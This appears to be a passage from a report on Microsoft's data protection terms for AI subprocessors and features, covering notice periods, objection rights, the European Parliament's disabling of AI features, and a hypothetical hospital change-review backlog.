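Even the 30 days' notice may not be firm. Microsoft announced the OpenAI setting in the Message center in July 2026, only 15 days before turning it on, though it may have met the contract by updating its separate list of subprocessors earlier. Microsoft tells customers to check which AI subprocessors are on, because some are enabled by default. A few help Microsoft build features or troubleshoot, so employees may not see any change when these are added.

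Under the April 2025 edition, the terms in force when a customer renews apply for the rest of the subscription. A hospital that renewed in April 2026 could therefore argue that it is still entitled to six months' notice, at least for functions it already had. Microsoft (2026) issued another edition in November, so a customer should find out which edition applies to its subscription before relying on any of these notice periods.

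### What an objection costs

A Microsoft customer that rejects a subprocessor, and can't or won't rely on a switch to turn it off, may end its subscription without penalty if it gives written notice before the notice period ends. If the product belongs to a suite, the termination covers the whole suite. A hospital that objected to one AI company would therefore lose its email, calendar and shared files, and would have 90 days to extract its data. PPC Land reasonably concludes that the cost of leaving is prohibitive for most organisations.

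This makes the switch more valuable than the right to object. It also makes 30 days a tight limit for organisations that need a data protection impact assessment, the formal study the GDPR requires before high-risk processing. Oliver Schmidt-Prietz, a lawyer quoted by PPC Land, says internal review "cannot still operate like an annual vendor refresh". Schmidt-Prietz wants organisations to decide in advance who reads the notices, who may accept a new AI company, and whether the business can really disable the function. A firm will have no good options left if it discovers in the third week that its payroll depends on the function.

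Regulators have more bargaining power than a single clinic. PPC Land reports that the data protection commissioner of the German state of Hesse negotiated with Microsoft for three years over seven deficiencies in its contract, including poor notice of new subprocessors. In November 2025 the commissioner concluded that organisations could use Microsoft 365 lawfully, partly because Microsoft had committed to give six months' notice of most new subprocessors. Six months after that decision, Microsoft shortened the notice period for AI subprocessors.

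### New abilities from the same supplier

Article 28(2) applies when a new company handles the data. If Microsoft adds email sending to Copilot using a model that Microsoft runs itself, no new processor is involved, so customers have no grounds to object under that provision. Microsoft similarly distinguishes in its documentation between models it hosts, where data stays with Microsoft, and models from AI subprocessors.

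As a result, contracts can give customers the strongest notice of the changes that affect behaviour least. Replacing one company's model with another's in Researcher may barely alter the reports, but it requires notice because it adds a new subprocessor. By contrast, customers heard through the Message center that Copilot in SharePoint had gained the ability to reorganise a whole document library, a feature Microsoft planned to run on an OpenAI model.

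Under the DPA's clause on new features, if Microsoft attaches data protection terms that are materially worse for the customer, it must let the customer decline the feature without losing existing functions. The clause gives customers no right to decline if a feature only adds abilities and the terms stay the same. Microsoft also defines providing a product to include "enhancing user productivity, reliability, efficacy, quality, and security", which is broad enough to cover a good deal of new software.

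New features sometimes come with worse terms. The 1 August entry in Microsoft's *Summary of Changes* (2026) adds Web IQ to the exceptions to the DPA. Web IQ lets developers connect AI applications to information from the web. SAMexpert's *Microsoft Product Terms Update August 2026* (2026) warns that customer data used with it will leave the customer's compliance and geographic boundary. Web IQ is not on by default, because a bank's developers would have to choose to build with it, but they could easily assume that it comes with the terms the bank approved for Microsoft's other products.

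Microsoft's summary lists 23 dated updates between November 2025 and November 2026, eight of which touch the privacy and security terms. Many are trivial, such as removing a discontinued product. The list omits the 22 May cut in notice for AI subprocessors because that change was in the DPA, which Microsoft publishes separately, so a lawyer who read every update on the list would have missed it.

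### Contract terms that would help

A customer can look for four protections: a feature that stays off until the customer opts in, advance notice, a testing period, and a lasting right to refuse. Existing terms partly provide each one.

| Term | When it applies | What the customer gets | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's DPA, April 2025 | New subprocessor with access to customer data | Six months' notice and a right to end the subscription | No right to keep the service without the subprocessor |
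| Microsoft's DPA, May 2026 | New AI subprocessor | 30 days' notice and a right to disable it until at least six months after notice | What happens after six months |
| Microsoft's DPA, April 2025 | New feature with materially worse data terms | A right to decline it and keep existing functions | New abilities on unchanged terms |
| Anthropic's addendum | New subprocessor | Reasonable notice and 15 days to object | Silence counts as consent |
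| EU rules for critical banking services | Important change in subcontracting | The supplier waits for approval or the end of the objection period | Services the bank doesn't classify as critical |

Health care comes closest to an opt-in, because some regulated workspaces keep features off until the HIPAA contract covers them. The weakest protection is the test period. Microsoft's Deferred track provides one, but as a setting, not a term of the DPA. Previews are a poor substitute because Microsoft advises customers not to use most of them with personal or regulated data. A hospital can test a preview with invented patients to see whether an agent sends messages without asking, but this won't show which real folders the agent can open.

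A hospital with enough bargaining power could ask for a single clause to fill the main gap, requiring the supplier to keep certain new features off until the hospital turns them on. The clause would apply to any feature that can reach more patient data than before, take a new kind of action, or pass data to another company. It would also have to cover changes to existing features, since a supplier could otherwise add a sending function to a drafting tool and call it an improvement.

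### The European Parliament's refusal

In February 2026 the European Parliament used its own settings, rather than a contract, to disable built-in AI features on work devices used by members and staff. In an internal email quoted in Politico's *EU Parliament blocks AI tools over cyber, privacy fears*, its technical support desk said that some features sent data to cloud services for tasks the device could have handled itself. The desk was still assessing how much data suppliers received, and said that until this was clear, "it is considered safer to keep such features disabled".

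The Parliament declined to specify which AI features it had disabled, but The Next Web's *The European Parliament pulls back AI from its own devices* (2026) mentions writing assistants. Cyber Security News' *EU Parliament Blocks AI features on Corporate Devices Over Cybersecurity Concerns* refers to tablets and phones, while Computing's *European Parliament switches off AI features over data fears* includes laptops and calls the measure temporary. Email, calendars and document editors kept working. Digital Watch's *AI features disabled on MEP tablets amid European Parliament security concerns* reports that the Parliament also advised members to review the AI settings on their personal devices, since work email can end up there too.

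The European Parliament disabled AI functions on lawmakers' devices as a precaution, and the OECD's entry, *European Parliament Disables AI Functions on Lawmakers' Devices Over Security Concerns* (2026), records no harm. The decision shows that a large institution can refuse an added feature and keep the product. The Parliament needed only to decide that it didn't yet know enough, without proving that data had leaked.

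The drawbacks are harder to measure. In July the Parliament was building its own platform, EPGenAI Hub, with models from OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and Mistral, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *European Parliament builds its own AI platform for MEPs*. According to PCWPlus' *Saját AI-platformot kap az Európai Parlament*, the platform is meant to keep draft laws and other sensitive documents out of public chatbots, and could open more widely from September. The Parliament took on the work of running a platform, and its staff went at least five months without the features it had disabled.

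PCWPlus puts the Parliament's daily AI users at about 2,100 people, a fifth of the staff. That figure doesn't distinguish approved tools from private ones, and without a count from before February, nobody can tell whether the refusal pushed people toward public chatbots. The new platform also didn't settle how members should use AI. *Roberta Metsola warns MEPs that AI cannot replace debate in EU lawmaking* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in November the Parliament was preparing new rules and its president told members not to rely on AI when drafting laws.

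### A hypothetical example of review capacity

In this invented example, a hospital receives 40 software changes a month, spread evenly. Its review committee can assess 12 a month and takes them in order of arrival. Each change goes live 30 days after its notice, and the hospital leaves it on even if the committee has not yet reviewed it.

The backlog grows by 28 changes a month. After six months the hospital has received 240 changes and assessed 72, which leaves 168. The most recent 40 are still within their notice period, so 128 are live without a review.

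The committee falls behind much sooner than that. Each change waits slightly longer than the one before, and the first to go live unreviewed is the eighteenth, which arrives about two weeks into the first month. With six months' notice, the first change to miss its review deadline would arrive after about 11 weeks. Longer notice only delays the problem as long as 40 changes arrive a month and the committee reviews 12.

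An administrator could sort the changes as they arrive by whether each one accesses new data, allows new actions, or sends data to a new outside company.

| What the change adds | Changes a month | Response |
|---|---|---|
| None of these | 24 | The administrator records it, which takes five minutes |
| New data or new actions, but not both, and no new outside company | 10 | The privacy officer checks the settings, which takes half an hour |
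| A new outside company, or both new data and new actions | 6 | The committee assesses it |

The committee now has six changes to assess and can assess up to 12. The other 34 take about seven hours of staff time a month, plus the time to sort them.

| Result | No sorting, 30 days' notice | No sorting, six months' notice | Sorting, 30 days' notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes sent to the committee each month | 40 | 40 | 6 |
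| Backlog after a year | 336 | 336 | 0 |
| Live without the planned review after a year | 296 | 96 | 0 |

The last column depends on how many changes are serious. The committee can keep up if no more than 12 of the 40 changes each month need its attention, but at 15 its backlog would grow by three a month. Sorting also introduces a new error, because the administrator may classify a change as lesser when it needs review. If that happens with 5% of the 34 lesser changes each month, about 20 a year will miss review.

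ChangePilot's list of ten changes for December 2026 gives some idea of whether these proportions are plausible. The Claude default clearly belongs with the committee, because it can bring in an outside company. A request to admit another company's notetaker would also go to the committee if the hospital used the planned list of allowed bots. The change that turns Copilot's notebooks into shared workspaces and Copilot's memory in Word both deserve a look from the privacy officer. The memory feature could matter if it carries patient details from one document into another. Two other changes, reports of outside notetakers and DLP for local agents, add protection that the hospital should want early. Only one or two of the ten would therefore go to the committee, even though ChangePilot selects changes that matter.

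Sorting works only if the administrator knows how the change affects the hospital. The supplier's notice may not include this, as hospitals that had turned agents off found with Researcher. An approval can also extend to more functions. schneider.im's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Anthropic models and compliance impact in the EU* notes that once a customer enables Anthropic, Copilot may use its models by default in Word, Excel and PowerPoint unless someone turns that off. The record of a decision should therefore list the functions it covered as well as the company.

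The example also assumes that the hospital turns nothing off. If it refused serious features as soon as the notice arrived, a backlog would delay new tools instead of leaving unreviewed ones in use.

### Security fixes and new features

Suppliers reply that if each customer had to approve each change, security fixes would arrive late and the product would split into many versions. They are right about the fixes. In the unsorted example, a patch that arrived after six months would wait another 14 months for the committee. No hospital would have benefited from holding the repair for review when Copilot was summarising labelled email in early 2026.

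The point about versions is weaker, because a customer can refuse a feature without staying on an old version of the software. Microsoft runs one service in which some tenants have Claude and others don't, and it can fix that service for all of them without changing any tenant's setting.

Each added switch makes a product harder to test. Ten independent on-off settings produce 1,024 combinations, and no supplier will test them all, so some faults may appear only in a combination that few customers use. This is a good reason to offer a few broad controls, such as one for outside AI companies and one for agents that can send messages, instead of a switch for every button. It is also a fair reason to limit how long customers can refuse a feature, provided they learn the deadline early enough to find another product.

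Most changes should be easy to classify. The supplier can immediately install a patch that closes a vulnerability and gives the software no new data, actions or recipients, but a new agent can wait. The difficult cases are changes that improve security but also add new data, actions or recipients, such as a security tool that protects email by sending it to another company for scanning. If the repair and the scanning work separately, the supplier could install the repair immediately and leave the scanning off. If they don't, and attackers are already using the vulnerability, the supplier may have to install both and tell customers the same day what data the other company receives.

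Microsoft's Data Protection Addendum authorises improvements to productivity and security in the same line. A customer negotiating its own terms could ask for separate provisions, so that security repairs are installed immediately and the customer can choose whether to accept other changes. The supplier would still decide how to classify each change, so the contract should require it to give its reasons in the notice of the change.
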